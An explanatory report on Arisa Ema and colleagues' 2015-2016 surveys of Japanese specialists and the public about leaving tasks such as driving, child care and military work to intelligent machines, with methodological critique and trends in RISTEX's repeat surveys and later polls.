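# Arisa Ema and colleagues' surveys of opinion on the future of AI in Japan

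## Who ran the surveys, whom did they ask, and what did they ask?

In December 2015 and February 2016, a team led by Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo asked 1,822 people how far they would leave eight areas of life, including driving and child care, to intelligent machines over the next ten years. Her research group, Acceptable Intelligence with Responsibility (AIR), ran the surveys with the Research Institute of Science and Technology for Society (RISTEX), part of the publicly run Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST). The respondents were AI researchers, other scientists, scholars in the humanities and social sciences, policy staff, science fiction writers, lawyers, media workers, people in religious occupations and members of the public.

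The results were published in three papers in 2016. Ema's *Relationships between humans and machines*, a two-page paper for the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), compares all eleven groups of respondents on the eight areas of life. *Automated driving, nursing, disaster prevention* (Ema, Akiya and colleagues, 2016) reports on both surveys at greater length in a Japanese journal, the *Journal of Information Processing and Management*. *Future Relations between Humans and Artificial Intelligence* (Ema, Akiya and colleagues, 2016) is an eight-page article in English in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*. It covers only the December survey, so it leaves out the lawyers, media workers and religious respondents surveyed in February, but it covers the rest of the questionnaire in more detail.

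### AIR, RISTEX and the Japan of 2014 to 2016

Ema works in science and technology studies, which examines how science, technology and society shape one another. Her CV lists a 2012 doctorate with a dissertation on public attitudes to surveillance technology. She co-founded AIR in 2014, according to her Tokyo Forum speaker profile, *江間 有沙*. The group brought computer scientists together with philosophers and social scientists. Eleven of the IEEE article's twelve authors were also investigators on a later AIR project. JST's *Acceptable Intelligence with Responsibility* lists their posts, which range from the National Institute of Informatics to a department of animation culture and a centre for stem cell ethics.

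Ema had a modest grant of 3.25 million yen for the two years from April 2015, according to KAKEN, Japan's database of research grants. Her co-investigators were Naonori Akiya of Yamaguchi University and Hiromitsu Hattori of Ritsumeikan University. The grant paid for a platform where AI researchers could talk with scholars in the humanities and social sciences, with specialists in science communication and policy as intermediaries. The platform's work included the questionnaire and interviews at places that had introduced robots. RISTEX and the International Institute for Advanced Studies also supported the surveys.

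Taking part fit RISTEX's job, which its *Social issue survey report* (2019) describes as linking researchers with people who have a stake in a social problem, such as charities, companies and government agencies. The two partners later divided the analysis, with AIR comparing the groups and RISTEX tracking public opinion over time by putting the same questions to new samples of the public until 2018.

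Besides AIR, Ema listed four Japanese initiatives from 2014 and 2015: the ethics committee of JSAI (2014), a study group on AI and society, a preparatory group for a robot law society and a study group on artificial general intelligence (all 2015). The study group on AI and society, AI社会論研究会, started in February 2015, and its founders remarked that Japan had less scholarship of this kind than Europe and America. One founder, Tomohiro Inoue, later helped Ema circulate her questionnaire. In January 2016, between the two surveys, the cabinet adopted the Fifth Science and Technology Basic Plan. Its goal was a "super smart society" in which people live alongside robots and AI, and it called for dialogue among researchers, citizens, the media, industry and policy makers.

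AIR justified its survey with responsible research and innovation (RRI), a European policy idea that the people a technology will affect should help shape it from an early stage. Ema had already applied RRI to artificial general intelligence in a 2015 report, *汎用人工知能*, arguing that a technology that could alter people's value judgements and ways of living needs many kinds of participants "from upstream". A practical problem in organising such a dialogue is that the participants may disagree about matters on which they have never compared views. The survey was meant to supply what Ema called baseline knowledge for joint research.

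### From "when" to "how"

Earlier surveys of opinion on AI had mostly asked about machines equal to humans. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts about "human-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. A 2015 Monmouth University poll in the United States described AI as machines that think and make decisions like humans.

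Ema objected that nobody had yet built such machines. Pollsters who start from them ask what will be feasible in twenty or thirty years, and whether machines ought to replace people at work. She called this view technologically determinist because it treats technology as developing on its own course and overlooks how society shapes it. Asking *how* machines will take over tasks, instead of *when*, reveals intermediate stages, such as a person doing the work with a machine's help. In the IEEE article, Ema and colleagues added that moral standards also change. They expected people and machines to change each other through use, so they thought it more useful to find the present gaps between stakeholders than to debate a distant end state.

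This criticism seems right for polls meant to guide design, but it is less fair to Müller and Bostrom, who wanted forecasts. Events can confirm or refute a predicted date for human-level AI, and an expert can offer one without any view on how elder care should work. AIR gave up that kind of check to ask questions that a parent or a driver could help answer. It also collected no evidence on what Japanese respondents thought of machines that match or surpass people, because its questions covered only familiar kinds of services and went no further than 2025.

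The choice of words followed the same line. The authors dropped "artificial intelligence", a term that other pollsters had tied to human-like machines, and wrote of "intelligent machines and systems" (IMS). They defined these as services that automatically detect and judge a person's state or wishes and supply what the person needs in advance. Respondents read a list of examples:

- medical and health checks by machine
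- self-driving cars
- smartphone services that manage a schedule or advise on decisions
- advanced computer games
- household appliances that can hold a conversation or run while nobody is home

Most of these existed in some form in 2015, so the answers stayed close to respondents' experience. The list is also very mixed. A respondent thinking of a game console and one thinking of a self-driving car could answer differently for reasons unrelated to their professions.

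The surveys may not have avoided the term "AI" completely. RISTEX's *超スマート社会の社会受容性調査* (2019), the report on the repeat surveys, prints several items in full, and these use the phrase "intelligent machines and systems, including artificial intelligence (AI) and robots". RISTEX states that the questions stayed the same from 2015. If the printed wording is the original, members of the public did see the term in parts of the questionnaire.

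The European model of RRI names researchers, policy makers, business people, innovators and the public as the stakeholders to consult. Ema and colleagues added science fiction writers, arguing that many AI researchers have said publicly that science fiction influenced their work. Their example was the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who said that he paid attention to science fiction writers. Ema also cited the influence of fiction and anime on society as a whole. She defined the group to include people who write, edit or make articles, novels, music or video, so the label "science fiction" fits some of its members loosely.

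### The questionnaire

At the centre stood eight scenarios, each with a short list of tasks.

| Scenario | Tasks named in the questionnaire |
|---|---|
| Driving | steering, speed control, navigation, parallel parking, collision avoidance |
| Child care | playing, lulling to sleep, watching, feeding, bathing, disciplining |
| Elder care | toileting, bathing, feeding, moving the person, companionship |
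| Life decisions | school entry, jobs, marriage and divorce, pregnancy and childbirth, inheritance |
| Health care | diet, exercise, sleep, smoking, alcohol |
| Creative work | music, painting, writing, making games |
| Disaster prevention | rescue, search, clearing rubble, help with distribution, predicting damage |
| Military activities | reconnaissance, guarding, combat, spying, defence, rescue, help with distribution |

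For each scenario respondents chose one relation between people and machines for the next ten years:

1. only humans do it
2. humans take the lead and use IMS as a tool
3. IMS take the lead while humans monitor and manage them
4. people rely on IMS almost completely
5. do not know

The first four options form a scale of reliance. The important step is from 2 to 3, where the initiative passes from the person to the machine. Respondents then picked reasons for their choice, such as fewer mistakes, greater reliability, convenience, worry about private data, or the belief that humans should do the task themselves.

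Each scenario groups different tasks under a single choice, which limits what we can infer from an answer. Someone who would gladly send a machine to look for survivors or deliver supplies in wartime, but would never let one fight, can't say so and must choose some average of the two. Feeding a child and disciplining one also share a single choice.

The other difficulty is that the scale mixes wishes with forecasts. In the English version, the first option is about what only humans "should" do, while the second and third are about what humans or IMS "will" do. The Japanese options use a neutral verb, so respondents still have to decide whether the question is about what is desirable or what is likely. One of the reasons they can choose, "more realistic", suits a forecast, while another, that humans should do the task, suits a moral judgement. Two people could tick the same option, one with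 approval and the other with resignation, and their reasons would only partly distinguish them.

The rest of the questionnaire covered wider attitudes. Respondents said how much they thought IMS had spread since 2005 and would spread by 2025, and which direction of development they preferred. They also rated ten statements, whose Japanese text RISTEX later published. Four of these concern danger and the pace of change:

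- the use of information technology hides dangers that nobody can foresee
- people will be unable to keep up with its progress
- those who want its convenience must accept some risk
- people should use it on their own responsibility

The other six statements are about who should be in charge. Respondents judged whether researchers tend to press on without considering social and environmental effects, whether experts should set the direction of research, and whether citizens should help to evaluate influential technologies. They also said whether researchers, the state and companies can each prevent misuse. All ten statements refer to "information technology", a much wider term than IMS, although the English article presents the answers as opinions about IMS. A person who agreed that unforeseen dangers exist may have been thinking of data leaks or computer viruses.

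Another question was when society should start to think about a technology's ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI), the effects on rights, law and everyday life that researchers study alongside its development. Respondents could choose the first ideas and plans, laboratory development, trials before the technology enters society, practical use, or later improvement. They could also answer that there was no need or that they did not know. The question directly tests support for RRI, since a supporter would pick one of the early stages.

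Ema counted seven sections in the questionnaire, whereas the English article lists five. Part of the difference is probably that the English list omits items on trust, in which respondents rated the ethics and openness of researchers, companies and the state.

### Who answered

The first survey ran online from 1 to 7 December 2015. The researchers sent the questionnaire to the mailing lists of learned societies and of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan, posted it in a Facebook group and handed out flyers at symposia. They received 822 replies. Being on a mailing list says little about a person's work (anyone may join the JSAI list), so the researchers grouped people by their main academic society and how they described their own approach to IMS. They excluded 21 people they could not classify, which left 801 in five groups. A survey company provided a comparison group of 500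 members of the public.

The second survey, from 1 to 14 February 2016, filled gaps in the first. This time all 500 respondents came from the survey company, which looked for people by occupation.

| Group | Number | Men | Graduate degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| **December 2015, through lists and events** | | | |
| IMS researchers | 110 | 88% | 90% |
| Humanities and social science researchers | 112 | 77% | 82% |
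| Policy makers and funding staff | 79 | 86% | 82% |
| Science fiction and other creative work | 45 | 78% | 24% |
| Scientists and engineers outside IMS | 455 | 91% | 93% |
| **December 2015, through a survey company** | | | |
| Public | 500 | 50% | 6% |
| **February 2016, through a survey company** | | | |
| IMS researchers in private firms | 150 | 94% | 8% |
| Law | 150 | 85% | 12% |
| Government and strategy | 100 | 94% | 12% |
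| Media | 50 | 56% | 2% |
| Religion | 50 | 90% | 18% |

Few of the people who received the December questionnaire filled it in. About 1% replied from the JSAI list (64 of roughly 4,300), the Virtual Reality Society of Japan (12 of about 1,000) and the Philosophy of Science Society (6 of about 500). The rate was 14% for the science fiction writers' association (28 of about 200) and 29% for a small network for the study of science, technology and society (19 of 65). An expert network run by Japan's Science and Technology Foresight Center supplied 56% of the 822 replies, with 464 of its 2,060 members (23%) responding. The other lists and the events together produced 260 replies from about 8,850 people, or 3%. Another 98 replies came through personal messages from RISTEX and from acquaintances, but the number of people contacted this way is not known.

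Most respondents from the expert network were probably among the 455 scientists and engineers outside IMS, since the other four groups together have only 346 people. The network's good response rate therefore applies little to the groups most important to the comparison. The 110 IMS researchers were recruited largely through channels with very low response rates, and 36% of them named JSAI as their main society.

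Self-selection of this kind can distort results badly. If a fraction *r* of a list replies, the average among those who replied differs from the average of the whole list by (1 − *r*) times the gap between those who replied and those who did not. JSAI's response rate was 1.5%, so if enthusiasm for machines were 10 percentage points higher among the members who answered than among those who did not, the survey would overstate the list's enthusiasm by 9.9 points. At the expert network's 23% response rate, the same gap would produce an error of 7.7 points. Nobody knows the real gap or its direction. People who volunteer for a questionnaire on AI and society may well care more about social questions than their colleagues do, in which case the IMS researchers in the survey would look more engaged than their field.

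Chance also adds error, especially in small groups. For a random sample, a reported share of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points with 500 people, 9 with 110 and 15 with 45. Small differences between the science fiction group and any other group therefore mean little, even without considering who chose to answer.

Sex and education complicate the comparison with the public. Half of the public sample were women by design, compared with 12% of the IMS researchers. If men in general were 10 points more willing than women to let machines drive, this difference alone would produce a gap of almost 4 points between the two groups, which could account for a small observed gap but not a very large one. The groups differed even more in education, since nine in ten IMS researchers had a graduate degree, compared with 6% of the public. In the conference paper, Ema compared whole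 groups without adjusting for either factor, so the differences between IMS researchers and the public are partly differences between highly educated men and a more ordinary cross-section of people.

RISTEX describes the public respondents as randomly selected within bands of sex and age. But they were drawn from a survey company's panel, and random selection within a panel cannot correct for who joins it. The age bands ran from the twenties to the sixties, so the sample excluded people aged 70 and over.

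Of the "policy makers", 44% worked at universities and 22% at public organisations, so the group includes many academics. Only 8% of the IMS researchers in private firms had a graduate degree and another 26% a university degree, whereas 90% of the December IMS researchers had been to graduate school. Either corporate and academic AI work in Japan drew on very different people, or the survey company's category included many people whom a university would not call researchers. A difference between the two groups could reflect employer, training or method of recruitment, and the surveys provide no way to separate these explanations.

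In the IEEE article, Ema and colleagues called the February survey "a preliminary investigation" and announced an additional survey for the near future. The magazine published the article on 12 December 2016, ten months after the survey. RISTEX had finished questioning a second sample of the public three days earlier.

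## How much did each group want to leave to machines?

Respondents were most willing to rely on machines for driving, disaster prevention and military activities. They most wanted people to stay in charge of creative work and of life decisions such as jobs and marriage. In all eight scenarios, the public chose "only humans" more often than any other group did. Science fiction writers favoured machines most, followed by IMS researchers. The groups differed most on driving. About 40% of IMS researchers and science fiction writers would rely on machines almost completely, compared with about 10% of the public.

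Ema and colleagues noted in the IEEE article that most respondents did not expect people to depend completely on machines within ten years, even for driving.

### How the answers became scores

To compare the groups, the researchers averaged each group's answers on each scenario. They scored the four degrees of reliance from 1 ("only humans") to 4 (relying on IMS almost completely) and excluded "do not know" answers.

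The table uses the 2015 public sample as an example. RISTEX published this sample's answers on five of the eight scenarios, split each time into two subgroups, such as people who need a car in daily life and people who do not. The table combines the subgroups to give totals for all 500 respondents, so its figures, including the averages, are reconstructed from rounded percentages. AIR's papers show each surveyed group's average scores in a chart.

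| Scenario (public, 2015) | Only humans | Humans lead | IMS lead | Almost completely IMS | Do not know | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 6.6% | 39.4% | 32.0% | 10.6% | 11.4% | 2.5 |
| Elder care | 12.0% | 48.0% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.2% | 2.3 |
| Health care | 24.6% | 42.4% | 16.0% | 5.0% | 12.0% | 2.0 |
| Creative work | 28.8% | 38.0% | 13.8% | 7.6% | 11.8% | 2.0 |
| Child care | 36.0% | 40.6% | 9.8% | 2.4% | 11.2% | 1.8 |

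For driving, the percentages correspond to 33, 197, 160 and 53 people, and another 57 did not know. The 443 who gave an opinion averaged (33 × 1 + 197 × 2 + 160 × 3 + 53 × 4) / 443, or about 2.5.

An average of 2.5 could come from a group split between the two middle options or from one split between "only humans" and almost complete reliance on machines, so the score alone doesn't show that the public mostly chose the middle options on driving. Health care and creative work have the same average, but creative work drew more answers at both extremes.

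Averaging also treats every step on the scale as equal, so moving from no machine to a machine used as a tool counts as much as moving from a tool to a machine that takes the lead, although many people would think the loss of initiative matters more. Driving would still come first and child care last under any scoring that rises with reliance, because driving has the larger share of answers above every step of the scale. The order of health care and creative work could change.

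Leaving out "do not know" answers affects the public's averages more than the specialists', because about 10–15% of the public gave this answer, compared with at most 5% of the professional groups. The public average for driving would fall to about 2.35 if all 57 undecided people had chosen "only humans", and rise to about 2.7 if they had all chosen almost complete reliance on machines.

People who were less involved in an activity were also more likely to be undecided about it. On health care, 24% of people who did not look after their health answered "do not know", compared with 7% of those who did. The same tendency appears in all five scenarios, so the public averages give extra weight to people who were more involved.

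### Collective and personal decisions

In the Japanese journal article, Ema and colleagues explained the pattern by suggesting that people accept machines in areas where introducing AI requires social consensus, but keep control over personal decisions. They put driving, disaster prevention and military activities in the first group and life events in the second. Ema placed creative work with life events.

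The distinction between personal and public decisions does not explain the answers on child care and elder care well. Families make many of the decisions in both, and the questionnaire listed feeding and bathing under each. Yet 36% of the public would leave child care only to humans, three times the share for elder care. Child care also scored below creative work, although raising a child is no more personal a choice than writing a novel. Driving also involves both personal and public decisions, since legislators decide whether self-driving cars may use the roads and households decide whether to buy one.

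Physical danger explains much of the pattern equally well. Rescue, combat and clearing rubble can injure or kill the people who do them, and driving errors cause accidents, while choosing a school or composing music carries no such risk. Elder care could fall in between because moving a person is hard physical work.

In *「知的な機械・システム」と責任に関する意識*, Arai (2018) analysed answers from 2015 and 2016 about "intelligent machines and systems", apparently from the same survey series. He found weak support for human labour in "public goods and services such as disaster prevention and military jobs". In economics, a public good is one that benefits everybody, whether or not they pay. This category covers disaster prevention and military work, two of the three areas where respondents relied most on machines, but not the third, driving, because a private car journey is not a public good.

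Arai also reported that respondents saw child-rearing as women's responsibility, and linked this to the benefits that women and children gain from parenting. This suggests another explanation, that people may keep the tasks they value for their own sake. It would account for the low scores of both child care and creative work. In RISTEX's 2015 figures, 42% of people with experience of child care wanted only humans to do it, against 31% of those without. The gap narrows to about 9 percentage points when "do not know" answers are excluded. Experience of elder care made almost no difference to the "only humans" share, at 13% and 12%.

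Ema and colleagues also mentioned that Japanese science and technology policy already supported intelligent machines in driving, disaster prevention and military activities. Respondents may have expected more where the government was already investing.

The eight scenarios cannot separate these explanations, because the areas that call for collective decisions are also the ones that are dangerous and have policy support. A better test would include a collective decision without physical danger, such as allocating school places, and a dangerous activity that individuals choose for themselves, such as mountain climbing.

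Ema found that people who supported using machines for driving, disaster prevention and military activities chose the reasons "fewer mistakes", "more realistic" and "more reliable". People who wanted only humans to do these tasks chose the same reasons, so the two sides disagreed about whether machines or people were more dependable.

For life decisions and creative work, the common reason for not leaving them to machines was that humans ought to do these things themselves. The few who would hand them over cited convenience, ease or realism. Accident records could persuade someone who doubts that a car can drive safely, but evidence of good performance would probably not persuade someone who believes that people should make their own decisions about marriage.

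### The gap between specialists and the public

The make-up of the samples can't easily explain such a large difference over driving. Half of the public respondents were men, compared with 88% of the IMS researchers. If every member of the public who would rely almost completely on self-driving cars were a man, the share among men would be about 21%. A group with the same proportion of men as the IMS researchers would then reach only about 19%, less than half the 40% reported for the IMS researchers.

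Self-selection is harder to rule out because few people on the researchers' mailing lists replied. But it could explain the whole gap only if researchers who favoured almost complete reliance were between five and six times as likely to reply as their colleagues. That seems unlikely, though a smaller bias could have exaggerated the gap. The figure for science fiction writers is less reliable because it is based on only 45 people.

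Ema's two statements about IMS researchers in the conference paper are hard to reconcile. She first wrote that they often chose to leave tasks to machines except in driving, disaster prevention and military activities. Elsewhere, she gave a figure of about 40% for driving for both IMS researchers and science fiction writers. She may have meant that IMS researchers did not stand out from other specialists in those three areas, but she did not explain. In the IEEE article, Ema and colleagues described both groups as eager to choose almost complete reliance on machines, which broadly supports the 40% figure.

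The other professions fell between the public and the IMS researchers. On driving, disaster prevention, military activities and elder care, policy makers and funding staff were closer to the enthusiasts than humanities and social science researchers were. Ema hoped the groups in the middle could act as a bridge. An intermediate average is weak evidence that they could, because people can hold moderate views without understanding either side or wanting to mediate.

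The middle groups she describes appear to include the lawyers, government staff, media workers, religious respondents and corporate IMS researchers from the February survey. If so, even people in religious occupations chose "only humans" less often than the public did. Like the public sample, the February respondents came from a survey company, and few had graduate degrees. Their middle position could therefore reflect recruitment or education as much as profession.

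The papers also differ in the statistical significance they report. A *p*-value is the probability of finding differences at least as large as those observed if the groups held the same views. Ema and colleagues reported values below .0001 for every scenario. Ema reported .0060 for military activities, .0016 for elder care, and values below .0001 for the other six.

The papers may have compared different sets of groups, or treated "do not know" differently. All the *p*-values are below the usual threshold of .05, so both versions support the conclusion that the groups differed. But the test assumes random samples, and a low *p*-value does not show that a difference is large.

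### Expectations and worries

In all six groups of the December survey, about 20% thought that IMS had spread "a lot" since 2005, and 40–50% answered "so-so". But roughly 60% of the specialists expected IMS to spread "a lot" by 2025, compared with 40% of the public.

This difference may explain part of the gap in reliance, since a specialist who expected rapid change could choose a high level of reliance without approving of it.

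Groups with similar scores on the scenarios could hold very different views of the dangers. Science fiction writers and IMS researchers were both among the keenest to see machines introduced, but Ema and colleagues found that the writers were very pessimistic about unforeseeable risks, while the researchers worried much less about them.

The public also worried about information technology. In RISTEX's 2015 figures, 71% agreed that its use hides dangers nobody can foresee, and only 4% disagreed. When asked what made them uneasy about the technology, 63% agreed that even its developers would find it hard to control. Still, 45% agreed that anyone who wants the convenience must take some risk, and 15% disagreed.

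Confidence in those who might prevent misuse was limited:

| Who can prevent misuse? (public, 2015) | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Companies | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| The state | 25% | 43% | 32% |

The public trusted researchers more than companies or the state, but 40% thought researchers tend to press on without considering social and environmental effects.

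The sharpest disagreement over who should steer research was among academics. IMS researchers tended to think that experts should set the direction and that they could consider the social implications themselves. They were also rather reluctant to share their expertise with other communities. Ema and colleagues described humanities and social science researchers as the opposite. Among the public, 38% agreed that experts should decide, 14% disagreed and 48% chose the neutral answer.

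Ema and colleagues called science fiction writers the group most eager to take part in evaluating IMS, and the public the least interested. But the relevant statement in RISTEX's published questionnaire is that *citizens* should take part in evaluating influential information technology, and somebody can agree with that without wanting to take part themselves. The article also describes science fiction writers as passive about public engagement, which is hard to reconcile with their supposed eagerness.

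Respondents gave only modest support to the early discussion that RRI recommends. Ema and colleagues reported that they preferred to consider ethical, legal and social implications at the "practical phase", ahead of the idea or basic research phases. RISTEX's more detailed options make the public's preference clearer:

| When should society start to consider the implications? (public, 2015) | Share |
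|---|---|
| Ideas and planning | 12% |
| Laboratory development | 13% |
| Trials before the technology enters society | 41% |
| Practical use | 11% |
| Later improvement | 5% |
| No need | 1% |
| Do not know | 17% |

Only a quarter chose the two earliest stages, so the public did not share AIR's enthusiasm for starting "from upstream". But about two thirds wanted the discussion to begin before a technology came into general use. The English phrase "practical phase" can wrongly suggest that the public was content to wait until products were on sale.

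## Did public opinion change after 2015?

The Japanese public expressed less worry about information technology in 2018 than in 2015, and fewer people wanted only humans to do child care, health care or creative work. But most of the drop in worry was matched by a rise in neutral answers, and "do not know" became more common. Support for relying almost completely on machines for driving rose until 2017, then fell.

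These figures come from RISTEX, which asked a new sample of 500 people the same questions each December from 2016 to 2018 and published the four-year comparison in October 2019. Because the respondents differed each time, the series shows how the totals changed but not which people changed their minds. The specialists took no part after the first surveys, so the series can't show whether the gap between them and the public closed.

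### Attitudes to risk and responsibility

Two random samples will differ by chance even if opinion stays the same. When the true share is *p* and each sample has *n* people, the difference between the two results stays within 1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) in 95% of cases. With 500 people a year, this limit is about 6 percentage points for shares near 50%, 5 points for shares near 20% and just under 4 points for shares near 10%.

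| Answer given by the public | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | Change since 2015 larger than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information technology hides dangers nobody can foresee | 71% | 65% | 63% | 61% | Yes |
| Even developers will find it hard to control | 63% | 59% | 60% | 54% | Yes |
| Researchers press on without considering effects | 40% | 36% | 39% | 33% | Yes |
| Society should consider ELSI before general use | 65% | 62% | 58% | 54% | Yes |
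| Do not know when to consider ELSI | 17% | 20% | 23% | 24% | Yes |
| Researchers and engineers can prevent misuse | 42% | 38% | 36% | 37% | No |
| Companies can prevent misuse | 29% | 28% | 26% | 28% | No |
| The state can prevent misuse | 25% | 26% | 26% | 26% | No |
| Those who want the convenience must accept some risk | 45% | 45% | 47% | 42% | No |

Between 2015 and 2018, the public became less alarmed but no more confident. Agreement about unforeseeable dangers fell by 10 points, while neutral answers rose from 25% to 33% and disagreement rose only from 4% to 6%. On whether developers could keep control, agreement fell by 9 points, neutral answers rose by 9, and disagreement stayed at 8%.

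Some of this may reflect how people filled in the questionnaire. The middle answer became more common in ten of the eleven five-point questions that RISTEX compared, whatever their subject. People who have lost interest in a topic or are hurrying through a survey also tend to choose the middle answer. Better understanding is a less likely explanation, because the share who said they understood IMS at least fairly well rose only from 38% to 40%.

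Support for considering a technology's implications before it comes into general use fell by about 12 points, which is awkward for AIR because it wanted society to discuss technologies early. A rise in "do not know" answers accounts for 7 of those points. The number of people who saw no need to consider the implications at all rose from 6 to 17, but remained tiny.

In its notes on the charts, RISTEX highlighted answers that had moved in the same direction every year. For example, the share who rated the ethics of companies developing IMS as low fell from 29% to 25%. Such a steady trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because four different numbers in random order will rise or fall without a break one time in twelve, and a fall of 4 points could be due to chance.

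The test also assumes random sampling, which an online panel does not provide. A change in who joined the panel could shift the results without any change in public opinion. The 2017 sample looks unusual because 61% of its members said they looked after their health, compared with 70% in 2015 and 66% in both 2016 and 2018. Chance would rarely produce a gap as large as that between 2015 and 2017, and the nation's habits are unlikely to have worsened and recovered so quickly. The comparison between 2015 and 2018 is therefore safer than any conclusion that depends on 2017.

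### What people would leave to machines

The table again combines RISTEX's published subgroup results, weighted by subgroup size. It leaves out disaster prevention, military activities and life decisions, for which RISTEX gives no yearly results.

| Scenario | Only humans, 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | Do not know, 2015 | Do not know, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child care | 36% | 31% | 25% | 28% | 11% | 17% |
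| Creative work | 29% | 29% | 18% | 21% | 12% | 18% |
| Health care | 25% | 28% | 19% | 17% | 12% | 17% |
| Elder care | 12% | 11% | 11% | 9% | 10% | 15% |
| Driving | 7% | 8% | 5% | 6% | 11% | 15% |

Between 2015 and 2018, the share of people choosing "only humans" fell by more than chance would explain for child care, creative work and health care. The falls for elder care and driving could be due to chance, though few people had chosen "only humans" for these in 2015.

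Fewer people insisted on humans in 2018 than in 2015, but not many more wanted machines in charge. For child care, 41 fewer respondents chose "only humans", while 27 more did not know and only 12 more chose either of the two options that give machines the leading role. Even among those who gave an opinion, the share choosing "only humans" fell from 41% to 33%, slightly more than chance would explain. Opinion on creative work moved more clearly towards machines, with the share who would let them take the lead under human supervision rising from 14% to 20%.

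Most of the change in opinion on child care came from people who had done it themselves. The share answering "only humans" fell from 42% to 29% in this group and from 31% to 27% among people without experience, so the two groups were almost level by 2018. This weakens the idea, which the 2015 figures had seemed to support, that people who have raised children are especially keen to keep the work for humans.

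For driving, the share who would rely almost completely on machines rose from 11% in 2015 to 13% in the next round and 17% in 2017, then fell to 12% in 2018. The rise to 2017 is statistically significant, and the fall is only just significant. The share changed most among people who said they needed a car in daily life, from 9% in 2015 to 19% in 2017 and 13% in 2018. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, between the last two rounds, which could have put some people off. But the unusual 2017 sample could equally have produced the whole peak. Willingness to hand over driving was not measurably different in 2018 from 2015.

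### Surveys since the series ended

Several later surveys of the Japanese public covered related topics. *人工知能の開発・利用に関するリスク認知調査* (Tanibe, 2026) studied which risks people expect from AI. *AIを用いた避難支援システムに対する認知* (Yoneyama, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared views of ten AI systems, including one that recommends evacuation routes in a disaster. *AI規制に対する日本の事業者と市民の考え方に関する調査から考える今後の展望* (Ogawa, 2024) covered citizens' and companies' views on regulation. *1 in 4 Believes AI Could Replace Friends, Family* reported the results of a poll about communication by the news agency Jiji Press.

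| Survey | Date of survey | Respondents | Closest RISTEX question | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanibe | December 2024 | 1,000 panel members aged 20–69 | Unforeseeable dangers | Roughly |
| Yoneyama and colleagues | December 2023 | 1,000 panel members in Tokyo aged 20–69 | Ability of the state and companies to prevent misuse | Loosely |
| Ogawa | Not stated | 1,000 panel members aged 20–69 who had at least heard of AI | Who should take the lead | Loosely |
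| Jiji Press | Not stated | People aged 18 and over, number not stated | None | No |

The best match is with Tanibe, who asked whether the spread of AI would create risks that nobody had imagined before. Almost 66% agreed, more than for any of the five specific risks listed, such as unemployment or excessive trust in AI. RISTEX's figure for unforeseeable dangers was 61% in 2018. The difference could be due to chance, and the wording also differed, since RISTEX asked about dangers already hidden in "information technology". Tanibe also excluded people who failed an attention check, which may have reduced careless neutral answers. The two surveys suggest that this worry remained widespread, but they can't show whether it rose or fell after 2018.

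Tanibe found that people who felt AI was close to their own lives were slightly less likely to expect unforeseen risks, while people with more scientific knowledge were slightly more likely to expect them. If both patterns also held earlier, wider use of technology could have reduced worry between 2015 and 2018, even though people did not think they understood the technology better.

Ogawa's response options were the most similar to RISTEX's scale of reliance. Respondents could say that humans should do a task from start to finish, that AI may assist but a human should make the final judgement, or that AI may make the final judgement. Just over 70% chose the middle option for each of four tasks: detecting cancer, estimating the risk of reoffending, screening job applicants and assessing loans.

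This does not show a rise from the 41% who in 2018 wanted humans to lead in health care with help from machines. RISTEX's health care scenario was about diet, exercise and sleep, not diagnosis. Ogawa also offered no "do not know" answer and no option for machines to lead under human supervision, so people who might have chosen either had to pick a different answer.

The group interviews that Ogawa held in November 2022 show another difficulty with such scales. The moderators described a recruitment system in which a manager approved every decision. Almost all the 12 participants at first thought that the AI decided alone, or underestimated the human role. Respondents to the RISTEX questionnaire had no such explanation when they had to distinguish a machine used as a tool from a machine under supervision, so they may have made similar mistakes.

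Trust in institutions seems to have stayed low. Yoneyama and colleagues found that 24% of their Tokyo respondents trusted government bodies to manage the risks of AI, and 22% trusted companies. RISTEX's 2018 figures for trust in their ability to prevent misuse of information technology were 26% and 28% respectively. Even so, many people evidently want the state to act. Of the Tokyo respondents, 70% held government bodies responsible for managing the risks. Ogawa found that 55% leaned towards firm oversight by the government or industry bodies, while 12% preferred to leave matters to companies.

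The evacuation system was the most popular of the ten that Yoneyama and colleagues described. 14% thought it dangerous and 49% saw a benefit in it, although only 30% felt they understood how it worked. This fits the readiness to use machines in disaster prevention that AIR found in 2015, but it does not measure a change, because recommending a route is a different task from searching for survivors and the Tokyo respondents were not asked whether a person or a machine should lead. Yoneyama and colleagues considered the public's expectations excessive, because an AI system will seldom have complete information about blocked roads, fires and flooding.

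Jiji Press found that 25% expected more advanced AI to replace their friends and family, while 65% did not. None of the eight scenarios corresponds to this forecast about personal relationships.

General questions about AI give very different impressions of public opinion depending on their wording. Ogawa found that 72% leaned towards the view that AI products would improve life and only 5% towards the view that they would cause anxiety. In Tanibe's survey, 46% thought AI's advantages outweighed its disadvantages. Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* (2026) describes the public as strikingly pessimistic, citing a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, with about 1,000 respondents in Japan. It adds that the Japanese answers were slightly less negative than in 2022. Opinion could appear to have improved or worsened since 2015 depending on which of these results is used for the comparison.

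Two later studies, like AIR's, compared developers with other groups. Ogawa interviewed ten technology companies and three medical start-ups in early 2023. Seven of the 13 supported rules proportionate to risk, and six feared that strict laws would hold back innovation. Ogawa concluded that companies and citizens largely agreed, but comparing open interviews with a multiple-choice survey can't measure how far the two groups differ. In elder care, Chiba University's *Survey shows broad openness among users* (2025) reports that general openness to robots influenced both users' and developers' willingness to adopt home-care robots, while other influences differed between the two. Neither study repeated AIR's questions, so they do not show whether the gap AIR found between specialists and the public has narrowed.

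### Driving and creative work by 2025

Respondents to the questionnaire said what they would leave to machines in 2025. Later events therefore show how practice compares with what people said they would accept, but cannot prove their answers right or wrong.

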